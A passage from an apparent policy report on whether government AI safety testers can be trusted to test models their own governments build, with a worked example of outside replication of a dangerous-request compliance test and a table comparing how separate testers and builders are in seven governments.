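No one has identified a biased test by these governments, but this is only weak evidence that their tests are fair. To find bias, outsiders need a published result for a named model and a way to repeat the test, and few governments have published such results.

Outside researchers can more easily repeat an official test when the model's weights are public. Suppose official testers reported that a national model complied with 5 per cent of 300 dangerous requests, and a foreign university found 12 per cent with 300 similar requests. If the model's true rate were the same in both tests, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 500 attempts. The university would have good reason to ask the official testers about the gap, but it could not conclude that they were biased, because they might have used different settings. A few hundred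 requests cost little to run, so even a small university could do this for every open national model that a government reports on.

Outsiders who repeat an institute's tests cannot discover which reports it never published or which tests it chose not to run. To check for these gaps, they need a list of all the tests the institute has planned, with dates, before it knows the results. South Korea's list of 42 models is a start, although the institute published it after the tests and without scores. The list would be much more useful if it marked the state-backed models and gave the number of testing hours each model received.

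None of the governments in the table clearly puts its builders and testers in separate ministries, and none has an independent statutory body for testing. Where a country has more than one kind of builder, the table gives the closest relationship first.

| Government | Who tests | Who builds, funds or promotes | Degree of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Safety institute in ETRI | ETRI's laboratories; the science ministry's national model project | Two units of one body for ETRI's models; two bodies under one minister for the national models |
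| India | Safety institute of the IndiaAI Mission, with university partners | The same mission | Two units of one body |
| European Union | AI Office's safety unit | AI Office's innovation units; EU funding programmes | Two units of one body |
| Japan | Safety institute under the industry ministry | The industry ministry's support for developers | Two bodies under one minister |
| France | INESIA, a network of public bodies | Inria; the public investment bank | Partly one body, through Inria; otherwise closest to two bodies under one minister |
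| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | The national SEA-LION programme | Two bodies with a shared government sponsor, closest to two bodies under one minister |
| China | Shanghai AI Laboratory, among others | The same laboratory | One body; it is unclear whether separate teams do the two jobs |
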